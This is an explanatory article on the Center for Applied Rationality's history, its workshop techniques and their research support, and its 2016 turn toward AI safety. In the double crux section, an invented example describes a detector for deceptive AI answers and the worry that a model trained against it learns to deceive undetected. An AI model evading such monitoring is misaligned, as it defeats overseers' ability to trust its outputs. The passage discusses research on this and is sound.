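# Rationality training and the Center for Applied Rationality as an attempt to improve the thinking of AI alignment researchers

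## Why people worried about AI set out to teach better thinking

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning. It came out of a small community of writers and researchers who believed that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and that the people trying to prevent this would have to think better than clever people ordinarily do. From about 2009, members of this community tried to teach better thinking through essays, most of them on the website LessWrong. They added residential camps in 2011, and four of them founded CFAR in 2012. CFAR had close ties with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which worked on the theory of safe AI. Many of CFAR's participants and much of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning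 to choose how to do the most good.

Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute and wrote most of the early essays, argued roughly as follows. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and nothing in physics rules out a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If it could also improve its own design, it might quickly surpass human abilities, a possibility the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Its actions would then depend on its goals, and human minds are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The builders would therefore have to choose the goals well and ensure that they lasted through each round of self-improvement.

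In 2011, Yudkowsky was working on that matter of survival, trying to explain how an AI that can edit itself could keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die, and a self-editing agent should protect its goals in the same way. This informal argument breaks down when made formal. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and Yudkowsky did not know how a self-modifying machine could have grounds to trust its own conclusions. Nobody could build such a machine to check, so progress depended on people reasoning correctly about something they had never seen.

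Yudkowsky first worried about bad reasoning because it made recruitment harder. After years of failing to interest others in the problem of AI, he decided to go back and explain the basics. He thought that people who had never noticed scope insensitivity (the tendency to care about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand) would always prefer a charity for sick kittens to an institute for AI theory. By 2011, he reported that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started writing.

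Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008 and co-founded CFAR, extended the diagnosis from the audience to the researchers. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, compared problems of different sizes to sweeping different numbers of floors. One floor needs somebody who sweeps well, and 250 floors need somebody energetic who notices mistakes and gets faster. For 10<sup>25</sup> floors, skill and general competence are not enough. Somebody has to invent a wholly new method, which takes accurate beliefs about a great many things. Salamon put the risk from AI in this last class. The essay argued that more money and volunteers would help less than one might expect, because the world was short of "understanding of what to do with money" and because well-meaning people with wrong beliefs can do harm. It also held that CFAR and MIRI were short of funds, so money still mattered at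 the margin. Salamon's *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, which announced a change of mission in December 2016, said the bottleneck was "collective epistemology", the way a group arrives at its beliefs, more than the number of people who endorsed the cause.

An alternative to training people is to find those who already think well. Salamon argued that there were few of them, because people with very large amounts of rationality, competence and concern for the world would already be working on the problem, and few people were. This inference is weak because, as one reader objected, having a large effect on the world also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who do not reason carefully, so there may be many able thinkers who have had little visible effect. Another reader, Ben Pace, granted that the biggest problems call for novel ideas but asked how better rationality skills would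 produce them, which the floor-sweeping comparison does not explain.

### Rationality and intelligence

In this literature, rationality means forming accurate beliefs ("epistemic" rationality) and choosing actions that serve one's goals ("instrumental" rationality). Intelligence is the general ability to reason and solve new problems, which tests such as Raven's matrices measure by asking for the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich explained how a person can have plenty of one and little of the other.

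Stanovich divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces quick, automatic answers. The algorithmic mind can hold such an answer back and work through an alternative, which takes effort. The reflective mind determines whether that effort starts. People taking an intelligence test know that they face a problem and should do their best, so the test measures how well they sustain the effort once it has begun. It does not measure whether they would notice, on an ordinary day and without a prompt, that a quick answer needed checking.

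The correlations that Stanovich collected support this to varying degrees. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Success on questions of this type correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 to 0.5. The correlation is 0.25 to 0.35 for several probability tasks, 0.05 to 0.20 for reasoning with Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence), and near zero for the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, and one of 0.2 for a twenty-fifth, although short tests measure noisily, which lowers these figures.

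Experiments on framing suggested where training might help. They test whether people judge the same facts differently when the wording changes, for example when a shop presents a price difference as a cash discount or as a credit-card surcharge. When each person sees only one wording, intelligent people are swayed by it as often as anyone else, but when each person sees both, the more intelligent do slightly better. They can correct for the wording when something reminds them to, but they lack the habit of reminding themselves. Stanovich thought most people could learn simple strategies, such as deliberately considering the opposite of what they believe, because these take so little mental effort. He thought probability could be taught too, though with more difficulty.

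CFAR tried to teach habits of this kind and did not claim to raise measured intelligence. Yudkowsky had compared rationality to a martial art, in which huge muscles are optional and anyone with a working hand can learn to make a fist. He also took up a suggestion from a reader, Daniel Burfoot, that intelligence matters so much to how well people reason only because everyone is improvising. On this view, differences in intelligence would matter less if people were trained systematically. By 2010 LessWrong readers were also discussing how to amplify intelligence itself, but that was a separate project.

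### The essays of 2009

Yudkowsky started writing in November 2006 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and seeded it with those posts, arranged in "sequences" to be read in order. He was complaining about the results within days.

In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, posted on 13 March 2009, Yudkowsky asked why people who studied rationality seemed so ordinary. He wrote that they did not fill the top ranks of any profession that depends on thought, and that they looked like people of somewhat above-average intelligence with one more hobby. He argued that they had less systematic training in rationality than a first-degree black belt has in hitting people. Martial arts schools had improved over the generations because students wanted to become formidable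 and everyone can see when a punch lands. Rationality had no similarly visible test of success, which Yudkowsky called the blocking obstacle.

He proposed a specific way to remove it. Psychologists who tested ways of reducing bias typically had students practise for an hour and tested them two weeks later. A serious effort, he said, would assign half the applicants to one version of a three-month summer programme and half to another, then survey all of them five years later.

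Two days later, in *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned about what happens when nobody runs such comparisons. His example was psychotherapy, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes had described it in *House of Cards*. Patients in therapy improved faster than people who did nothing, but no school of therapy did detectably better than another, experience did not make therapists more effective, and talking to a professor from an unrelated field helped about as much. People gained status by founding their own schools, which were held together by charisma and a good story. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who meant to build an organised practice needed a control group, an experimental group and statistics. His picture of therapy was already becoming outdated, and readers pointed him to randomised trials in which cognitive behavioural therapy had outperformed other methods. If anything,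 this supports his argument, since the field improved by running the kind of trial he was asking for.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, wrote that he had developed the new craft's techniques while working on his own projects and that they might serve other people less well. A workshop would need nearly all of what he thought was still missing, which the LessWrong rerun of the post summarizes as ways to fight akrasia (failing to do what one has judged best), ways to coordinate groups, and methods of teaching, training and verification.

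### Alexander's objection

Within weeks, Scott Alexander, then a regular LessWrong contributor and later a widely read blogger, objected that he thought the community expected too much from studying rationality. In *Extreme Rationality*, Alexander (2009) coined the term "x-rationality" for whatever formal study adds to the good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. He had gained much clarity of mind himself, but he set that aside and asked about practical benefits such as money, status and scientific discovery.

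Alexander could find very few practical benefits. When a member named Vladimir Nesov invited readers to list what the material had done for them, only a handful replied, and most of what they listed was not very practical. Salamon, who had an impressive list, was surprised that there were so few others, since placebo effects and lucky timing alone should have produced some. Followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had promoted an earlier discipline of clear thinking called General Semantics, had not become unusually accomplished either, and the one who built an empire was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. Alexander also couldn't think of anyone who had started out merely above average, taken up x-rationality and become successful because of it.

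He explained this with an analogy from chemistry, where adding more of the other reagents produces nothing if one reagent limits the reaction. He thought the limiting reagent for most people was willpower. He also argued that people already reason fairly well about things that affect them directly, such as their own business, and that success depends on so much else that a modest advantage is too small to notice. He guessed that x-rationality and success correlate at about 0.1. As a test, he proposed that people count their conscious decisions for a week, noting how many x-rationality might have changed and whether they then followed through. After he tried this for a few days, his own answer was practically none.

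Some of the first replies argued that better thinking offered easy gains. One commenter wrote that people train for years for a career without looking up its pay or their odds of getting the job, and that a better thinker would check. Another answered that a reminder to check would be as useful as the whole site and take a fraction of the time to read. A third argued that a lack of rationalists at the very top is compatible with their doing better on average, because in a world where only lottery winners get rich, all the rich are people who bought tickets against the odds.

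Yudkowsky replied that the techniques were by-products of an attempt to design a mind, that he could not have done that job as he was in 2000, and that anyone who took on a similar problem would find far more of the essays indispensable. Alexander accepted this but called it the exceptional case. In his view, someone trying to understand and build a rational agent can use ideas that are merely interesting to a doctor, whose profession already has more good decision methods than most doctors use. For practical fields, he now guessed that a well-taught course in statistics and common biases might improve performance by 10 to 20 percent, with returns falling steeply after the first year. The two nearly agreed that such training had its best chance in alignment, though the only evidence for this was Yudkowsky's account of his own career.

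Ten years later, the blogger Jacob Falkovich examined how large a benefit a correlation of 0.1 would represent. *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (Falkovich, 2019) uses a survey of Alexander's blog readers in which the correlation between income and having arrived from LessWrong was −0.01. When Falkovich hypothetically raised the income of every LessWrong arrival by 25 percent, the correlation rose to only 0.02 and the chart looked the same as before. He would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1. A 25 percent gain, which anyone would be delighted to have, could therefore go unnoticed in survey data, and someone who got 3 percent better each year would achieve it in about eight years. The arithmetic is sound and refutes the idea that 0.1 is small, but it does not show that the benefit exists. The 3 percent is an assumption, and the observed correlation was slightly below zero.

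Alexander and Falkovich disagreed even about Bitcoin, where they had figures to judge by. LessWrong users had discussed it in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents, and 15 percent of the readers who came from the site later reported making more than $1,000 on cryptocurrency. Alexander gave the community a C for this, while Falkovich gave it an A, arguing that few of those readers had been around with money to spare at the right time.

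### From camps to an organisation

Some people tried despite the objection. According to a *New York Times* profile quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to get people thinking clearly about AI risk. That year the Singularity Institute held a "mini-camp" from 28 May to 4 June, then a Rationality Boot Camp from mid-June into August. The mini-camp's full title included existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

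A separate legal entity, the Feynman Foundation, was created that July. In March 2012 the organisers began offering prizes for exercises that would teach particular cognitive skills. Three more mini-camps followed between May and July, and on 10 July 2012 the foundation became the Center for Applied Rationality. The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names the four founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, and describes the work as teaching techniques to improve epistemic and instrumental rationality. Galef served as president until 2016.

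Salamon gave the clearest founder's statement of the purpose behind the techniques later, in 2016, when she wrote that CFAR existed to improve the thinking skill of "those who are most likely to actually usefully impact the world". Competence and concern for others were secondary goals, which CFAR would pursue only through better thinking. She ruled out emotional appeals for particular causes. She also named AI risk as one of humanity's most important problems, which conflicts somewhat with the commitment to better thinking, since an organisation that already has a view on the most important problem may find it hard to leave its students free to reach a different one.

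The standard of proof from 2009 was loosened in practice. When volunteers began to write exercises, one of them argued on LessWrong that it made no sense to wait for good measures, since newcomers who tried a unit on the sunk cost fallacy (throwing good money after bad) had enjoyed it and begun to notice examples in their own lives. Somebody replied that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same. CFAR later tried shorter classes before settling on residential workshops of several days. Salamon explained that participants at residential events were far more likely to give high marks when asked whether they were glad they had come, and that staff thought they took in the material more deeply. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a format, but the same objection applies, because a popular school of therapy could have cited them too.

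Alyssa Vance, a commenter on the same essay, asked what real problems CFAR's students had solved. Salamon listed practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting in the next year, and mentioned alumni who ran start-ups or did research for MIRI. She said there was "not much to point to as yet" for larger problems. This exchange took place in January 2016, nearly seven years after Alexander had looked for the same thing.

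### The bet

The founders were betting on a plan with four successive steps. The plan works only if every step does, and success at one step is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

1. **The right people attend.** Workshops have to reach people who could do alignment research, or who will shape it, and who would not have reasoned just as well without help.
2. **They learn the techniques.** Participants must still have them months later, and must use them when no instructor is there to prompt them. Stanovich's findings make this the hard part, because what clever people mostly lack is the habit of starting.
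3. **Their thinking improves.** Using a technique has to produce more accurate beliefs and better decisions, on questions that matter as well as on exercises. Alexander's doubts apply here with most force.
4. **Alignment research improves.** Better thinking has to turn into better work on the problem itself. A workshop might also help the field by introducing able people to one another or to an employer, but a gain of that kind would bypass the second and third links, and a good conference could produce it without teaching anybody to think.

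## What the workshops taught and how each technique is meant to work

CFAR's general course, called the mainline workshop, was residential and lasted four and a half days. Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)* that an hour-long talk was not enough. People left such talks excited, like someone who has just heard of push-ups and is excited about having strong arms, but very few of them then practised. The workshop combined lectures with activities and conversations between participants and staff. Sabien writes in *CFAR Handbook* that this format was meant to get people to try the techniques on their own problems and perhaps develop their own versions. Salamon mentions in *Comment reply*, her retrospective on CFAR, that staff also followed up with participants, sometimes months or years later.

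The fullest record of what the workshops taught is the *Participant Handbook* (2021), which Sabien first wrote in 2016 to refresh attendees' memories. It covers thirteen core classes and thirteen shorter "flash" classes. The introduction advises against using it as a stand-alone course. CFAR did not know what happened to people who tried, but guessed that usually "not all that much happens", just as reading about how to swing a tennis racket does little to improve one's tennis.

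Sabien did not think the techniques were the main thing, either. In the 2018 talk he called them "all sort of fake", meaning that CFAR had split a single broad skill into separate moves to give beginners something to practise. Staff and most alumni rarely worked through a whole procedure, and people who tried to collect all the techniques tended to stop improving early. If so, the workshops are hard to assess, because a researcher could count how often graduates use a technique but would miss the broader skill that the instructors most wanted to teach.

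The handbook uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking, which is similar to Stanovich's. CFAR's instructors agreed that quick reactions can mislead, but thought they also contain information that deliberate reasoning lacks. Several of the techniques are meant to draw out this information.

### The inner simulator

The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the wordless predictions people constantly make, for instance when they catch a falling pen or see from the way a friend enters a room that something is wrong. To use it deliberately, a person imagines a scene in concrete detail and notices what they expect to happen next, or how surprised they would be by a particular outcome. Someone who says a project will be finished in half the allotted time can picture that happening and may find they don't believe it.

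The main application is a planning routine called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. It has six steps:

1. Choose a goal.
2. Write a plan with specific actions and deadlines.
3. Imagine that months have passed with little or no progress, and notice how surprising that would be.
4. If it would not be a shock, explain what went wrong, as though it had already happened.
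5. Change the plan to prevent that failure.
6. Imagine failure again, and continue until it would come as a real surprise.

The routine is meant to correct the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take. Sabien cites an experiment in which asking people to be pessimistic was not enough to correct it. When 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, their average estimate was 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5.

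A vague input produces a useless answer, so Sabien recommends asking for examples whenever a conversation turns abstract. Intuition is also bad with large numbers, and it depends on experience. A driver who skids on ice for the first time will wrongly want to slam on the brakes. The need for experience limits the technique's use in alignment. Researchers have plenty of experience with their own unfinished papers, so they can usefully ask whether they would be surprised to miss a deadline. But nobody has experience controlling a machine more capable than its makers, so a feeling that some scheme for doing so would work is much less reliable.

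Another problem came up in the discussion of *when you already know the answer using your inner simulator*, a LessWrong post by someone who had learned the technique at a workshop. A reader pointed out that a person could imagine improving their life, fail to do it, and then feel guilty that reality had not matched what they had imagined. Someone replied that this sometimes happens, but that the simulator is fairly good at predicting "I'll just procrastinate and forget about this".

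### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan attaches something a person wants to do to an event that will happen anyway. The person chooses a goal, a trigger and an action, then rehearses the link between the trigger and the action. Sabien recommends ten complete run-throughs with closed eyes. In the handbook's standard example, for someone who wants more exercise, the trigger is the feel of a metal door handle at the entrance to a building, and the action is looking over at the stairs.

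The trigger is so specific because "when I go inside" is easy to miss. The action is so small because larger ones often failed. *Trigger-Action Planning*, the chapter as republished on LessWrong in 2022, reports that CFAR's early classes recommended actions such as taking the stairs. When staff followed up, they found that people had often learned to touch the door handle, feel guilty and berate themselves all the way up in the lift. A glance at the stairs only reminds them that they have a choice. If they have glanced for two weeks without ever taking the stairs, the chapter says the problem is something else and recommends a different technique.

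Choosing the trigger means working out where things go wrong. In his talk, Sabien drew a line leading to a good outcome and a second line branching off towards a bad one, such as having eaten a whole packet of biscuits. He looked for triggers shortly before the branch, at the branch, and a little way down the wrong path. People often realise what they are doing at that third point, and many then give up because they think the day is already ruined. Someone who has planned for that moment can stop halfway through the packet.

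Of the six techniques, trigger-action plans bear most directly on Stanovich's finding that clever people often don't think to check their quick answers. A trigger can be a thought or a feeling as well as a physical object like a door handle. For example, a researcher could use irritation at a critic's argument as the cue to ask what evidence would change their mind. Sabien wrote that every CFAR technique can be put in this form, so trigger-action plans might help participants remember to use the techniques after the workshop, when there are no instructors to prompt them.

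### Goal factoring

Goal factoring starts with an action that a person already takes or is considering. The person lists everything the action is supposed to achieve, looks for other ways to achieve each item, and then imagines living with the new plan to see whether anything is missing. The technique is meant to help because people often pursue a goal in a harder way than necessary, having never thought about the goal separately from the method. Sabien's example was someone who goes to law school to make their parents happy, when there must be easier ways to do that.

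Valentine Smith, one of CFAR's founders, used goal factoring on marking. He was teaching, writing dissertations and developing rationality seminars while commuting between two cities, and the hours he spent marking had begun to feel wasted. He listed what marking was for, including giving students feedback, measuring his own teaching and showing that he cared. Then he imagined a button that would achieve all of these without any marking and asked himself whether he would press it. He hesitated, concluded that the list was incomplete, and added to it until he had six goals and no longer hesitated.

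Next he brainstormed alternatives, sensible or not, such as assigning marks at random or making the course so hard that half the students quit. While doing this, he noticed that marking also made him and his students wait too long to find out how they were doing. He settled on a system in which students received the test problems one at a time and marked their own answers in a different pen when he projected the solution. It took a few attempts to get right, but it met all six goals with much less effort.

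The procedure depends on the list being complete. People leave out motives they would rather not have, such as wanting to look competent, and the replacement then fails for reasons they cannot see. They may also start with a conclusion in mind. Smith was careful not to look for an excuse to stop marking, and the handbook tells users to be ready to find that the original action was best. A researcher who applied goal factoring to writing papers would have to admit how much they were doing it to get a job, and might then find that no alternative worked as well.

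### Resolve cycles

In a resolve cycle, a person sets a five-minute timer and tries to solve a problem completely in that time, rather than make a plan for solving it. If that fails, they spend another five minutes listing helpful actions that could each be done in five minutes, and then do the most promising one. CFAR also called the exercise "Focused Grit". Kenzi Amodei developed much of the method in follow-up sessions after workshops and in "pair debugging", where two people work on a personal problem together.

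The five-minute timer is meant to counter the habit of calling something impossible before seriously trying. Sabien says he is guessing, but he thinks a short limit switches off several kinds of thinking that get in the way. People stop rejecting ideas for being silly, and they no longer need to ask every few minutes whether the project is worth it, since they can only lose five minutes. They also don't have to save their energy for later. Most people manage this just before a deadline, and the timer is meant to produce the same effect without the panic.

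Sabien presents the method with some embarrassment because it sounds like advice from someone who doesn't want to help. He also says that too many cycles in a row can exhaust people, and that the method suits people who hesitate too much better than those who already rush into things. Five minutes may be enough for an alignment researcher to write to someone who knows whether an approach has already failed, though it won't be enough to settle an open theoretical problem. In research, small tasks that can be finished quickly may crowd out the slow work needed to solve the problem.

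### Double crux

In many arguments each side keeps repeating its conclusion. Double crux directs both people to the beliefs underneath. A crux is a belief that holds up a conclusion, so that a person who gave up the belief might give up the conclusion too. If two people disagree about a statement *A*, a double crux is another statement *B* about which they also disagree, and which could change either person's mind about *A*. The handbook gives the steps as follows:

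1. Find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence.
2. Make it specific, by defining terms and, where possible, by asking what somebody should do.
3. Look for a double crux, either by comparing separate lists of cruxes or by talking it through.
4. Imagine that *B* has turned out true, then that it has turned out false, and check whether one's view of *A* really moves.
5. Repeat with the new disagreement.

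The technique is meant to get both people to accept the same if-then statements about the world. They may still disagree about *B*, but they now know what to find out.

Participants also had to assume that the other person was honest and well-meaning unless they had clear evidence otherwise. Sabien justified this by comparison with drawing marbles from a bag in which 70 percent are black. The best strategy is to guess "black" every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. Guessing "white" 30 percent of the time, to match the bag, is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Similarly, if most people argue in good faith, assuming that everyone does leads to the fewest mistakes. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every mistake equal weight, so the argument would not apply where trusting one dishonest person does more harm than doubting several honest ones.

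In an invented example, Mira wants to spend a year building a detector that reads an AI model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers. Her colleague Tomas thinks this would be a waste of time. They first agree on the question, which is whether Mira should build the detector instead of joining an existing project. She puts the chance that the year would be well spent at 70 percent, and he puts it at 20 percent.

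Each writes a list. Mira would drop the idea if another team were already doing the same work. That is a crux for her alone, because Tomas expects the detector to fail whoever builds it. But both lists include the question of whether a detector trained on a small model would work on a larger one. Mira thinks it would and Tomas thinks it wouldn't, so they appear to have found their double crux.

Then Tomas imagines that the detector has worked on the larger model and notices that he would still advise against the project. He had not written down his main worry, which is that developers would use the detector in training and the model would learn to produce deceptive answers that the detector misses. They repeat the process and settle on a stricter *B*, that the detector works on a larger model and still works after training that penalises every answer it flags. Mira thinks this is 85 percent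 likely and Tomas 15 percent. They also write down how likely the year is to be well spent if *B* is true and if it is false.

| | Mira | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that *B* is true | 85% | 15% |
| Chance the year is well spent if *B* is true | 80% | 75% |
| Chance the year is well spent if *B* is false | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance the year is well spent | 70% | 20% |

The overall figure is an average of the two rows above it, weighted by how likely each person thinks *B* is. For Mira it is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.70. Their if-then beliefs are almost identical, and nearly all of their disagreement is about how likely *B* is. A month's work on two small models could give them good evidence about *B*. If the result made both 95 percent confident in *B*, Mira's estimate for the project would rise to about 77 percent and Tomas's to about 72. If it lowered their confidence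 to 5 percent, both estimates would fall below 14 percent, and Mira would have lost a month rather than a year.

The method worked for them because one claim mattered far more than any other and they could test it. Some conclusions depend on many small considerations, none of which would change anyone's mind alone. Others depend on what people value, or on how machines that nobody has built would behave. Two researchers who disagree about such machines might identify their double crux correctly and still have no experiment to run. The method can also fail if people name a respectable reason instead of their real one, as Tomas nearly did. The handbook advises against using it when time is short or the two people are on bad terms. For heated arguments, CFAR had an exercise called "anti-crux", in which both sides list what they would still agree on however the argument came out.

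CFAR also taught internal double crux, in which one person conducts the same kind of conversation between conflicting beliefs or desires of their own.

### Focusing, and its use in research

The psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin wanted to know why only some patients made progress in therapy. He noticed that those who improved tended to search for words, hesitating and correcting themselves until they reached a statement they could stand by. Patients who arrived with a finished story got little from the sessions. Gendlin turned this search for words into a technique called Focusing.

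Focusing starts from a vague bodily feeling, which Gendlin called a felt sense, such as tightness in the chest at the thought of a meeting. The person gets comfortable, pays attention to the feeling and tries out a word or phrase for it, called a handle, then checks it against the feeling. Usually the first one doesn't fit, so they adjust it and try again, and a minute or more may pass between sentences. When a phrase does fit, people often report a click or release. The technique is meant to keep people from missing faint signs that an explanation is wrong because the explanation comes fluently.

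In research, the feeling is typically a suspicion that a concept or question is slightly off. A list of useful units in the comments on Salamon's retrospective says that Focusing helps people tackle the real question "instead of pushing words around". Suppose a researcher has defined deception as any output that leaves a user with a false belief, and the definition bothers her. She tries describing the problem as "too broad", which is close, and then as "it counts honest mistakes", which is closer. When she gets to "it never mentions what the system is optimised to do", the unease goes away, and she has a better question.

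She does not yet have a better definition. Sabien points out that a phrase can express a feeling exactly even when the feeling is mistaken. The relief shows that she has found out what was bothering her, but she still has to use ordinary arguments and counterexamples to check whether it should bother her. Beginners sometimes go straight to something traumatic and come out more anxious than before. The handbook says they need not go so deep, and suggests stepping back from "I'm feeling rage" to "something in me is feeling rage".

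### The evidence behind the techniques

CFAR rated its confidence in each class on a five-point scale from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". A class rated "anecdotally strong" has little or no formal research behind it, but staff refined it with feedback from participants.

| Technique | CFAR's grade | Published research | What rests on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner simulator | Firm | Studies of mental simulation and of imagining a result as already known | Murphyjitsu as a whole |
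| Trigger-action plans | Established and confirmed | Hundreds of tests of implementation intentions | Using the action only as a reminder |
| Goal factoring | Anecdotally strong | None on the technique | The whole procedure |
| Resolve cycles | Anecdotally strong | None on the technique | The whole procedure |
| Double crux | Preliminary/tentative | Related theory only | The whole procedure |
| Focusing | Firm | Gendlin's work with therapy patients | CFAR's partial version and its use in research |

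Trigger-action plans have by far the best support. They are CFAR's version of the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's implementation intentions, plans of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with 8,461 participants in total. On average, people who made such plans did better than those in comparison groups by 0.65 of a standard deviation. The handbook relies on this figure and on a similar one, 0.59, for the 34 studies of personal or health goals.

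The newest meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), is much larger and somewhat less favourable. It covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66 on thoughts, feelings and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 puts the average planner ahead of about 61 percent of people without a plan, and 0.66 puts them ahead of about 75 percent. The figure in the handbook is near the top of this range. By the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, these effects are small to medium. That is still impressive for a free technique that takes a minute, but CFAR reserved its highest grade for methods that "reliably have large and significant effects".

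The details of the meta-analysis support how CFAR taught the method. Effects were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal. CFAR insisted on the first two. It could not supply the third, but it recommended mental contrasting, which means imagining the goal achieved and then the obstacles in the way. In one study cited in the handbook, combining this exercise with implementation intentions reduced unhealthy snacking more than either did alone.

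These trials show that people who form a plan for a particular goal are more likely to act on it. They do not show whether people will keep making such plans for years without a researcher asking them to, or will use them to improve their thinking as well as their eating habits. The workshops aimed for both. The trials also do not directly support the glance at the stairs, because the plans in the research usually specify the action itself, and CFAR had deliberately weakened it to a reminder.

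The research most relevant to the inner simulator is on what psychologists call prospective hindsight. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues found that people who imagined an outcome had already happened could think of more plausible ways for it to come about than people who considered it as a possibility. This supports the fourth step of Murphyjitsu, but it doesn't show that people who go through all six steps finish more of their projects. According to the handbook, no formal research had tested the full routine.

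The grade for Focusing looks too generous. Gendlin studied which patients benefit from therapy, and his finding has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that people who are open to revising their story may do better for reasons unrelated to any technique. Even if Focusing helps patients, that is little evidence that it helps somebody choose a research question. The evidence for that consists of remarks like Salamon's that Focusing for research was included partly because it had sometimes played a role in concrete research progress. Her remark is better evidence than praise from participants, but she gives no count of successes or failures.

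The remaining three techniques are based on the experience of instructors and participants. Goal factoring applies the general idea of breaking a thing into parts, and Sabien says it does not come from any body of psychological research. He also says that the theory behind resolve cycles came after the practice. Robert Boice found that professors who wrote briefly every day were more productive than those who waited for long free blocks. This gives some indirect support for resolve cycles, but daily writing differs from a five-minute attempt to solve a problem.

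Double crux began as an attempt to find out why some disagreements go much better than others and turn the difference into a procedure. It draws on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved that ideal reasoners cannot continue to disagree if they start from the same assumptions and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Real people start from different assumptions and are far from ideal reasoners, so the theorem is a reason to be curious about disagreements, but it doesn't show whether these five steps resolve them.

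In the comments on Salamon's retrospective, someone evidently from CFAR listed their "top picks" among the workshop units for helping people think. The list includes the inner simulator, goal factoring, double crux, Focused Grit and Focusing, but not trigger-action plans. Trigger-action plans have the most evidence behind them, but they help people do what they have already decided to do, which matters less to alignment research than deciding well. The techniques that were supposed to improve judgement had only partial support from research, or none.

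### When two biases cancel out

Another commenter on the retrospective argued that even if every technique worked as intended, correcting one of a person's faults could make their decisions worse, because the faults may offset each other. The example was the planning fallacy and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to value a reward much less if it is even moderately delayed. Underestimating how long a project will take makes it look more attractive than it should, while steep discounting makes it look less attractive, and the two can roughly balance.

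A common formula for hyperbolic discounting values a reward *R* after a delay *D* at *R* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose a project requires 50 units of effort now and will bring a benefit of 100 in twelve months, and the person would be glad to have done it. If *k* is 0.2 per month, the benefit feels worth only 100 / 3.4, or about 29, so someone who forecasts the delay correctly will not start. Someone who wrongly expects to finish in four months will value the benefit at 100 / 1.8, or about 56, and will start. If a workshop corrects the second person's optimism without reducing their impatience, they will turn down a project they should have taken on.

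Murphyjitsu could have this effect, and it may do harm in alignment research, where the rewards are distant and a realistic forecast is discouraging. The example depends on the numbers, however. With a *k* of 0.05, the same person would value the benefit at about 63 even with an accurate forecast, and would start anyway. Letting the two biases cancel also doesn't help a person choose between two projects when they are far more optimistic about one of them. The commenter offered no measurements of how often the biases offset each other in practice.

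The commenter thought the mainline workshop was reasonably balanced and beneficial for most people, but worried that groups in effective altruism might borrow only some of the classes, particularly those that help deliberate reasoning overrule intuition. If the commenter is right, testing each technique separately would not be enough. An exercise could make people's forecasts more accurate and still make their decisions worse, which would only show up in a trial that tracked those decisions.

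## Workshops for future alignment researchers and the careers that followed

CFAR tracked what its alumni chose to work on more closely than any other decision they made. From 2015 it ran programmes for people who might become alignment researchers, and in 2016 it began counting the alumni whose careers had changed. At the end of that year it announced that its aim was AI safety, which some of its supporters, but not all, had long suspected.

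### The change of mission in December 2016

CFAR's connection with AI was much older than the announcement. MIRI narrowed its work to technical research in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems, find money to pay them, and leave the growth of the surrounding community to CFAR as far as possible. (Open Philanthropy is a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism.) In public, though, CFAR was "cause-neutral", meaning it offered to help people think better whatever their goals.

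Salamon gave up that position in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She wrote that staff had looked for a highly competent group already handling the problem of AI and had not found one. They had found students, researchers and managers in machine learning who wanted to think better, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to know how thinking can work on a subject as confusing as AI safety. She suspected that each dollar CFAR spent helping these people would improve humanity's chances of survival more than a dollar spent helping anyone else. She later added that CFAR was also too small to pursue every use of rationality equally.

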